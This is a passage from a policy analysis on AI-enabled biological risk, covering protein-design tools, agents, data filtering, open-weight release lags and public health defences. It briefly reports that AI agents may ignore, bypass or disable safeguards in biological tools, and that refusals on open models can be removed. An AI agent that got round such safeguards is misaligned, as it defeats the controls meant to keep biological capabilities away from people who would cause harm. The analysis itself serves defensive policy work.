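Binding is only one property, however, and a pathogen needs many properties that work together. The tools are also least reliable on cases unlike their training data. According to NTI, biological models still poorly predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* lists poor data, the complexity of biology and an inability to extrapolate as significant constraints. In one experiment described by Hanke and colleagues, researchers used AI to redesign proteins in a way that got past DNA screening software, but the proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests. Chan and colleagues found no published case of a new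 human pathogen going from AI design to experimental validation. A skilled team would therefore still need a lot of laboratory work to turn a design into a weapon, although published research can't show what a secret programme has achieved.

### General models that design proteins

Until recently, policymakers could treat design tools and general models as separate classes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) weakened that distinction by reporting that general models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*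 (2026). The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (very small antibodies), 128 (70%) bound to their targets, as did 179 of 272 fragments of antibody drugs (66%). These rates are much higher because the models started from proteins that already worked. OpenAI also reported that an unreleased model beat RFdiffusion 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer-scored design test, while GPT-6.2 came slightly behind it. Nobody has yet tested those designs in a laboratory.

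A law that covered only models trained on biological data would miss GPT-6.2. Regulators would do better to decide which models to cover by what they can do, as Pannu and colleagues propose with their "capabilities of concern". For now, the shift towards general models may make design ability easier to govern, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-6.2 but nobody can monitor a downloaded copy of RFdiffusion. That advantage would disappear once an open-weight general model could do the same work.

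### Agents that run the tools

Most design tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, type commands, write scripts and interpret technical results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents can increasingly take over these tasks, which would widen access to the tools even if the science did not advance.

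AI models can already run protein-design tools. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude run open-source design tools without human help on the designs. Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs (27%) bound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic considers 10% to 15% typical in the field and that the company did not use its most capable model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model, tested with the company's biological content filters switched off, could run protein-design workflows and reproduce published biological AI tools.

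None of this evidence shows what a novice could do with such an agent. Agents will probably first spread design tools from specialist teams to trained biologists who can't program but know what to ask for and can test the results in the lab. A beginner with a good design would still face the laboratory work that around 95% of participants in the large wet-lab trial failed to complete. Automation doesn't yet remove that obstacle. According to NTI, remotely operated laboratories can automate particular workflows but can't flexibly handle the range of tasks a human researcher performs.

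The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may also ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into the tools. It recommends placing controls on the agent and its software as well, with extra authorisation, logs and human review for riskier work. A developer would have to monitor the code the agent runs and the tools it uses, because the conversation alone may look harmless. These measures are feasible for a hosted agent, but when the agent runs on downloaded weights, there is no operator to apply them.

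### Reviewing a tool before anyone builds it

The obvious precaution is to assess a tool before its release. Smith, Rose and colleagues judged in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, an early paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that testing individual tools was not yet practical. They thought the risks were too poorly understood for regulation, so they recommended voluntary guidelines, regular reviews of the scientific literature and research into safeguards.

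Hanke and colleagues want the assessment to happen before developers train the model. This is more practical for design tools than for general models, whose abilities often surprise their makers. A group that sets out to predict how a virus might evade immunity knows its purpose before it writes any code. Reviewers would score the expected risks and benefits and recommend proportionate precautions, such as leaving out some data or limiting access. They could also agree on conditional precautions, such as the developer offering the tool only through managed access if it passes a certain test. In extreme cases, they could advise against building it.

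A model would need a review if it could reasonably be expected to have a capability of concern, or if it was trained on data in levels 1 to 4 of the Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale of sensitivity. Hanke and colleagues expect these criteria to cover only a small share of models, but the data criterion looks much broader. Level 1 includes ordinary sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals and plants, and the field's two most popular databases, the Protein Data Bank and UniProt, contain viral proteins. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 159 used the Protein Data Bank and 93 used UniProt. Up to a quarter of these models could therefore need a review unless their developers removed the viral entries. Starting the data criterion at a higher level would bring it closer to what Hanke and colleagues intend.

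A review also depends on honest referrals. In a university, the lead scientist would have to flag their own project, knowing this could delay it or endanger its funding. Few people combine expertise in AI, biosecurity and national security, and two reviewers may disagree about what is "reasonably anticipated". Slow or inconsistent reviews could also push projects to countries with weaker oversight. These are good reasons to start with a few high-risk projects, where even a rough review would be better than none.

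### Managed access to design tools

A developer can manage access to a design tool by keeping it on a server. It can let anyone use the harmless functions but require proof of identity, a legitimate purpose or a more secure computing environment for riskier ones. It can also filter requests. Google DeepMind, for example, explored blocking a small number of viral proteins on the AlphaFold Server. Managed access can be convenient for users too. NTI notes that a growing number of companies offer design services through web pages or programming interfaces, which give fairly open access to a tool while hiding its weights and data.

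Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through a programming interface. A university group whose grant has ended may lack the money to run a server or the staff to vet users, and publishing code helps academic careers. A government that wants managed access will probably have to pay for shared hosting.

Managed access would need to be selective. Restricting a tool achieves little if a similar one is freely available, or if an AI agent can rebuild it from a published paper and public data. Managed access works best for a tool that clearly outperforms the open alternatives and relies on data others can't get. Even then, people may get around it. NTI cites reports that unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement.

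### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill in the first place. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left certain viral data out of training. Until recently it was unclear how well this worked or how long the effect lasted.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests data filtering on ESM-2, a widely used family of open protein models. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but about as good as the unfiltered ones on other proteins.

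Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which are normally better at predicting what mutations do. On non-viral proteins, filtered models improved with size 99% as much as unfiltered models did, but on viral proteins they improved only 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range (13% to 60%).

The protection is easy to undo. Further training restored almost all of the lost performance, and an individual could afford it even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite similar findings for general language models, where leaving data out is far harder to reverse than refusal training but still not expensive to reverse.

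The experiment has limits. The team trained each model only once and used a single design, which was already relatively weak on viruses. The tests measured prediction, and nobody has established how a lower prediction score relates to the ability to cause harm. Still, the result is clear enough to guide policy. Excluding data is cheap, does little damage to other research and stops casual users from getting a dangerous capability by default. But it doesn't by itself justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

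### Controls on the most sensitive new data

Undoing a filter requires the missing data, so a government could try to control that data. It is too late to do this for most existing data, because the relevant sequences are already public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on data that laboratories have yet to produce. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest level covers data showing what makes viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms.

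The proposed controls become stricter with each level. They include logs of who used the data, alerts for unusual downloads and limits on how much anyone can copy. The most sensitive data would be kept in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved scientists run their code on the data and take away only checked results. English researchers already study health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

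This plan works only if a model needs the restricted data to learn the dangerous skill. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that restricting viral data may achieve little if a model can learn the same thing from distantly related organisms. The ESM-2 experiment is somewhat reassuring, because removing data on some viral families mainly hurt performance on those families. But a filtered model could regain part of its lost ability even without the withheld data. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise their levels if this became common. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both papers.

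I would still rank this among the better options, because it affects few researchers and has an identifiable control point.

Producing data of this kind takes a laboratory, trained staff and usually a grant, so the people who produce it are far easier to find than everyone who might download a model. The Belfer Center recommends a dedicated federal office to oversee biological data, with access controls based on sensitivity. It also recommends requiring AI developers to disclose more about the biological data they train on, which would help the office learn whether restricted data was used to train a public model.

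### Conditions on public research funding

Universities build most biological design tools, so research funders have considerable influence over these tools. A funder can require a risk review, a data filter or managed access before it pays, and can withhold later payments from a group that ignores the conditions. Funders can do this without a new regulator or proof that a finished tool is dangerous.

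Funders have barely used this power. A 2024 US policy on risky pathogen research recommended voluntary reviews for some computer models, but President Trump ordered it revised or replaced in May 2025, and the new version had not appeared when Hanke and colleagues wrote their paper. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice on misuse and has published little about how it enforces its terms. NTI runs a compact whose members promise to review projects before funding them, but the compact's guidance does not yet cover work done only on computers.

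Funding conditions do not cover privately funded work, and that gap matters more than one would expect from the number of university tools. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, although that group includes frontier language models. Funding conditions are a good first step for academic tools, but a government would need legislation to reach a company that builds a similar tool with its own money.

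### What openness is worth

Openness is customary in science, but it also has practical benefits. Of the models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 adapt an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2 alone. Small laboratories could not have trained all of these from scratch. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists the benefits of AI in biology as faster drug discovery, more efficient design of messenger RNA (the molecule used in some vaccines) and better cell therapies. Openness also helps safety research. Maiwald and colleagues could test data exclusion because the design and training code of ESM-2 were public. NTI warns that when tools are private, policymakers know less about what the best models can do.

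Restrictions would most hinder the scientists who defend against pandemics. A model that knows little about viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine or an antiviral drug. Hanke and colleagues give the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza but could also be misused to improve how a virus attaches to cells. They admit that methods for scoring benefits are underdeveloped, so a review could easily record the risks in detail and overlook the research it delays. This is a reason to restrict only the few most sensitive tools and datasets, and to give vaccine researchers quick access to them.

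### Restricting the release of weights

For general models, the decision to release weights is the last point at which a developer or government has control. Some developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best of these models refused less than half of its dangerous biology prompts. Users can also remove the refusals. Tests before release should therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards.

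A government could ban the release of weights for models above a capability threshold, or require developers to first offer such models only as a hosted service while outsiders test them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and waited until November to release its weights. A compulsory delay would restrict developers less than a ban, and they could still withhold the weights if testers found a problem.

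Either rule binds only developers the government can reach, and leading open-weight models come from both China and the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If the US government had blocked Ergo, attackers could have downloaded the more capable Kimi instead. A restriction by one country denies attackers an ability only while that country's open models are ahead of everyone else's. Such a restriction may still be worthwhile when a domestic developer is about to release the strongest open model in the world.

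International agreement would make such restrictions more useful. The Belfer Center proposes a risk-reduction dialogue between the United States and China, similar to past talks on nuclear terrorism. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, wants the two countries to cooperate on common norms for open models in biology, since anyone could misuse them and the danger crosses borders. NTI finds that rivalry makes official cooperation difficult, but that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts still work. Commercial pressure may also help. According to NTI, the Chinese company Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases to make more money.

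### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are among several groups that have measured the delay between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* adds a separate estimate for cyber skills. AISI tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and gives its estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

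| Estimate | Ability compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of earlier frontier models | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four months in general ability, with a range of three to seven months depending on the skill and the model. AISI's estimate for cyberattacks was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag has shortened. None of these figures measures biological ability. SecureBio also uses four months when it discusses biological safeguards, but that figure is for general capability.

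### What the delay is worth

Safeguards on closed models still have some value when capable and permissive open models are freely available, so SecureBio goes slightly too far in arguing that even the best ones then offer "little practical security." Suppose that each year of AI progress adds 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure) to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If closed-model safeguards worked perfectly and every attacker used the best open model, a four-month lag between closed and open models would keep the annual chance about 0.033 points lower than without safeguards. That would avoid about 33 expected deaths a year, worth roughly $290 million at the value Righetti places on a life. A seven-month lag would avoid about 58. The benefit is large enough to justify a moderately expensive safeguard, but it shrinks if open models catch up.

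The delay also gives policymakers some warning, because when a closed model reaches a worrying level, they can expect an open-weight model of similar ability, without dependable safeguards, a few months later. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was close to the company's threshold for novel weapons. If the delay in biology is the same as for other skills, a comparable open-weight model would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI has already found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks. This doesn't establish that Kimi is equally good at biology, but it is a strong reason to test whether it is.

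Most policies take more than a few months to set up from scratch. The new US rules on DNA orders, for example, take nearly a year to phase in. A government that waited for an open model to become dangerous would therefore act too late. It could instead use the most capable closed models as its signal to prepare. If one of them crossed a threshold, the government would automatically start biological tests of the leading open-weight models and speed up checks on DNA suppliers. Those checks still work when nobody controls the model.

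## How far existing biosecurity rules and public health defences go

Some sceptics of AI-specific rules want governments to put most of their effort into general biosecurity measures, such as DNA screening. An explainer from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Batalis works, argues that focusing on AI alone may distract from older gaps in biosecurity. It adds that policies on risky research already apply to the laboratory work needed to turn an AI-generated design into a real agent.

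Edward You, who worked on the first federal guidance for DNA suppliers as an FBI agent, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that today's approach still rests on foundations laid nearly two decades ago. The officials of that time drew up lists of worrying sequences but did much less to understand why customers wanted them, an older gap that better AI policy would not have fixed.

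### Safeguards on two paths to harm

Batalis matches safeguards to the steps of two different events, a deliberate attack and an accident during legitimate research.

| Step | Deliberate attack | Laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Surveillance and attribution, which make failure or capture look likely | None |
| Planning | Safeguards on AI models | Safeguards on AI models, safety training |
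| Funding | None | Safety conditions on grants |
| Materials | Pathogen controls, export controls, DNA screening | The same |
| Laboratory work | Customer checks by laboratories that work for hire | The same |
| Release | Intelligence and police work | Containment and safe practice |
| Spread | Outbreak detection, treatments, vaccines | The same |
| Publication | None | Review of findings that others could misuse |

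The eight steps are not equally important, so the sceptics are not necessarily right just because AI safeguards appear at only one of them. If most would-be attackers fail at planning, a safeguard there could prevent more harm than several others combined. The table is more useful for showing what each measure misses. For example, grant conditions don't bind terrorists, police work doesn't prevent careless spills, and only the measures against spread also help with natural outbreaks.

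### Controls on listed pathogens

The strictest US rule is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together. Anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin must register, regardless of who funds the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the country has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond this programme.

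An unregistered person who has a listed pathogen breaks the law however they got it, so the programme applies whether or not AI helped them. But AI may make the programme less effective. Registration and inspection protect the stocks in known laboratories, so they work best against theft. Someone who makes a pathogen from synthetic DNA doesn't need access to those laboratories, and AI help with that work would make this route more attractive.

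The list is also short. BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* summarises a think-tank report that counts 63 regulated agents and toxins and warns that a design tool could create a 64th. Batalis acknowledges that lists omit some harmful agents and cannot include unknown ones, and that a clever attacker can work around them. She still defends them because an imperfect list reduces risk compared with no oversight.

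For now, her argument is stronger. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones. The list will become less useful as altering viruses gets easier. Kaelber points out that AI has changed protein design most by raising the share of designs that work, from about one in a thousand in 2022 to as many as half in 2025, which makes such projects feasible for small teams.

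### Oversight of high-risk research

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its rules for the riskiest biology research with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as by making it spread more easily. It also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

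Work that only might have such a result can go ahead after review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal could qualify. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the dangerous outcome. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work raised no concern. A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

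The policy judges research by its likely outcome instead of by a list of organisms, so it can cover a novel agent. But this makes its coverage less certain. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous result if relevant experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", and two committees could easily disagree about what is non-trivial.

The policy's treatment of AI-designed agents depends on whether anyone plans to make them. It applies if a scientist uses software to design an agent and proposes to create it. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even when that work produces designs for novel agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the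 policy alludes to AI's risks without banning its use in hazardous projects.

This policy covers only laboratory work, which leaves a gap when one person designs a biological agent and another makes it. A team could publish a dangerous design without breaking the policy, and someone the policy doesn't bind could then try to build it.

The policy only "strongly" encourages the many institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, though ignoring this may harm their chances of getting federal money later. Institutions that do receive federal funding must report risky projects paid for by others. The government says that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The policy therefore mainly protects against accidents and the spread of dangerous knowledge.

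Agencies and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to put the new system in place. Meanwhile, a May 2025 order still suspends potentially dangerous federally funded work. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The policy says it does not prohibit the development of essential medical countermeasures, but in practice the review body will decide how much freedom vaccine researchers have.

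### Export controls and the weapons ban

The Commerce and State departments require licences to export certain pathogens, equipment and genetic sequences. These export controls can slow a foreign weapons programme that needs specialised goods, but they don't affect someone who buys everything domestically. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes export controls and DNA synthesis rules as the main safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that the authorities lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up.

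AI advice can also cross a border without any shipment for customs officers to inspect. The government showed in June, when it acted against Fable and Mythos, that it can use export controls on a hosted model, but blocking whole countries is a crude way to find attackers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described the people in its September misuse cases as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. Some of them had got around regional restrictions.

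The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or using biological weapons. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes it as poorly suited to the challenges of AI. A weapon designed with AI is as illegal as any other, but the treaty is weak because nobody can check whether countries comply. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

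UN Secretary-General António Guterres also told treaty members on 7 December 2026 that the convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Verification is already hard because the equipment in a weapons plant can resemble that in a vaccine plant. AI probably makes it harder, because design work on a computer leaves less for an inspector to find.

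Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have spent four years negotiating improvements in seven areas, including verification, for a review conference in 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that negotiators made progress in August on a way to review scientific developments but remained stuck on controls over transfers of materials and technology. They had five days of negotiation left to finish their recommendations. A scientific review system looks achievable and would help governments see early what AI makes possible, but it would not identify who is doing it.

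### Deterring states and tracing attacks

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that separates lone attackers from state programmes. A government may block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. It mostly can't stop another state this way, so it has to convince that state an attack would fail or bring retaliation.

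Retaliation requires attribution (working out who was responsible), which has a poor record. The FBI took nearly seven years to identify its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, and a National Academies review later concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. American politicians still argue over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. To improve attribution, Batalis recommends larger reference databases, more trained specialists, agreements to share samples between countries, and a national plan setting out each agency's role.

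Some AI rules would also help investigators. They could use logs kept by AI developers and DNA suppliers to find out who had requested what, at least when an attacker had used a hosted model or a supplier with good records. A state that used its own models and laboratories would not appear in either set of logs.

### Laboratories for hire

Cloud laboratories let customers run experiments by sending instructions over the internet to automated equipment. When Batalis surveyed US safeguards in December 2024, cloud laboratories had no biosecurity obligations, although many leading companies had adopted their own practices. She suggested that they verify customers, have a person approve each requested experiment, and keep records.

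AI increases the importance of this gap more than that of any other gap in the existing rules. A customer who hired a laboratory to carry out an AI agent's instructions would avoid much of the bench work that novices find hard. Batalis thought in 2024 that automated misuse was more realistic for chemistry than for biology. Commercial laboratories are a promising control point because they have known addresses, know their customers and see the requested work. A rule would be much easier to introduce before the industry grows.

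GovAI proposes physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop until someone reviews it. It also recommends creating a shared register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, and requiring biosafety certificates for access to the riskiest models. The certificates would connect AI policy to ordinary laboratory safety, since a developer that already checks a scientist's identity could also ask whether their laboratory is fit for the work.

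Ordinary laboratory safety needs more support. The main US biosafety manual is guidance, not regulation, and the federal rules on genetic engineering apply only to certain federally funded work. In a 2025 article listed by CSET, Batalis argued that proposed cuts to federal research funding threatened US biosafety. Cuts would also weaken enforcement, because a government that enforces safety through grants loses influence over any laboratory it stops funding.

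### Detecting an outbreak early

Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody suspected. According to *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, no major US government programme aims to watch continuously for new pathogens, and even monitoring of a known threat such as H5N1 influenza often runs months late.

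The Institute for Progress proposes spending up to $100 million a year to build a national system within two to three years, with AI helping to analyse billions of fragments of genetic sequence a day. In a separate proposal for the US military, it estimates a cost of about $5 million a site, including staff, and expects warning to arrive weeks to months earlier.

Hospital testing could also be faster. *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* reports that metagenomic results for a patient take from twelve hours to several days, mainly because preparing the sample is slow. It proposes a research programme to get samples onto a sequencing machine in under two hours for less than $50 each. AI can speed up the analysis but not the pipetting, so faster software alone won't meet these targets.

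### What two weeks' warning is worth

If one person catches a new virus and the number of people ever infected doubles every four days, about 33,000 people will have been infected after 60 days, or 15 doublings. If the authorities then take measures that halve new infections every four days, the outbreak shrinks as fast as it grew, so about as many people catch the virus afterwards as before. The table shows what happens if an earlier warning lets the same measures start sooner, assuming 1% of infected people die.

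| Warning arrives earlier by | Infected when measures start | Infected in total | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 33,000 | 66,000 | 660 |
| 4 days | 16,000 | 33,000 | 330 |
| 14 days | 2,900 | 5,800 | 58 |
| 28 days | 260 | 510 | 5 |

Two extra weeks of warning prevents about 91% of the infections and saves around 600 lives. At Righetti's value for a life, a $100 million surveillance system that provided this warning would pay for itself if such an outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, happened about once every 50 years.

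The benefit depends heavily on how fast the virus spreads. If infections doubled every eight days, acting two weeks earlier would cut the total by a factor of 3.4 instead of 11. A warning also achieves nothing until someone acts on it, so a government that spent the two weeks debating whether the signal was real would get the outcome in the first row of the table.

Sampling also has a limit, because a system detects a virus only once enough people carry it. Making the system twice as sensitive brings detection forward by only one doubling time, which is four days here. If sampling were the only cause of delay, moving from the first row to the last would require a system more than 100 times as sensitive. Faster reporting and decisions, where delays currently run to months, may therefore offer much of the cheapest improvement.

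### Slowing the spread until a vaccine is ready

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. AI can speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies, but Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within days, while trials and manufacturing took most of the year. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days.

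Even that would be too slow on its own for the virus in the example. If 33,000 infections kept doubling every four days for another 72 days, they would exceed the world's population. A real outbreak would slow down earlier as it ran out of people to infect, but a vaccine on day 100 would still arrive after most of the infections. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about a million infections by day 100, and the vaccine could protect nearly everyone else. With five days between one infection and the next, those measures would have to halve the number of people each infected person infects.

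Protective equipment and clean indoor air can help reduce transmission even when the pathogen is unknown. A standard N95 respirator filters at least 95% of the particles in its certification test, although a poor fit lets in more. Ventilation and filters remove virus from a room. Raising the rate from two to twelve air changes an hour cuts the long-run concentration to about a sixth, assuming the air mixes well and nothing else removes the virus. If 60% of transmission happened through shared air in rooms treated this way, the change would halve overall transmission. Cleaner air would not help much between people standing face to face, or against a disease that spreads by touch.

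Physical defences have to be manufactured and installed before an outbreak. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, warn that AI may help attackers faster than it helps defenders because these defences don't improve as fast as software. This is a strong reason to start with respirators and air filters, which take time to produce but don't depend on predicting the threat.

Recent decisions have not all gone in that direction. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that countries were still negotiating in September over the international system for sharing samples, which is meant to give vaccine makers quick access to new pathogens. In contrast, the Bipartisan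 Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) urges investment in AI for surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, and Friedrichs (2026), writing for a CSIS working group, calls on Congress to modernise surveillance and strengthen the response.

### Can general defences replace AI policy?

The case for general defences is strongest for threats that AI rules do little to stop. A classifier on a hosted model, for example, won't stop a state programme, a laboratory accident or a virus that jumps from animals to people. Kaelber, who rejects both complacency and predictions of an AI-made supervirus, calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence, and would add a few AI-specific measures.

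One objection is that defences built for natural diseases may fail against designed ones. An article in War on the Rocks argues that adversaries can now use computers to design agents that evade existing surveillance and defeat stockpiled treatments. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a RAND study that also found that biology favours attackers. The objection is serious for drugs, vaccines and tests made for particular pathogens, but it applies much less to sequencing that reads everything in a sample, and hardly at all to respirators. It is therefore more useful as a guide to which general defences to buy.

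A bigger problem is that public health measures start after people are infected, and the most effective ones disrupt ordinary life. Many of the general defences also don't exist yet. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, cloud laboratories have few obligations, and national metagenomic surveillance is still a proposal. The case for relying on existing safeguards can therefore rest only on those that work today.

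AI safeguards and public health draw on largely separate budgets, though they compete for legislators' attention and for a small number of biosecurity specialists. A RAND plan from August 2026 proposes nine measures, including managed access to information, controls on materials, detection of misuse and deterrence. Steph Guerra, its lead author, told Axios that the threat calls for layers of defence that reinforce one another (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) similarly recommends filters for AI tools alongside better surveillance and enforcement of existing controls on materials. Anthropic's policy proposal has sections on developers' duties and society's resilience.

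Each kind of defence leaves less harm for the other to prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards on AI and DNA orders stop half of all attacks, and that a strong public health response prevents 90% of the harm from those that succeed. Without the response, the safeguards would prevent 50% of the expected harm. The response alone would leave only 10% of that harm, so adding the safeguards would prevent a further 5% of the original total.

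A country with excellent surveillance, clean air and fast vaccines would therefore have less reason to accept burdensome restrictions on AI. Few countries are close to having these defences, which would take years to build. The safeguards that developers and DNA suppliers can run now are worth more until those defences exist, so a legislature could reasonably make the burdensome ones expire unless it renews them.
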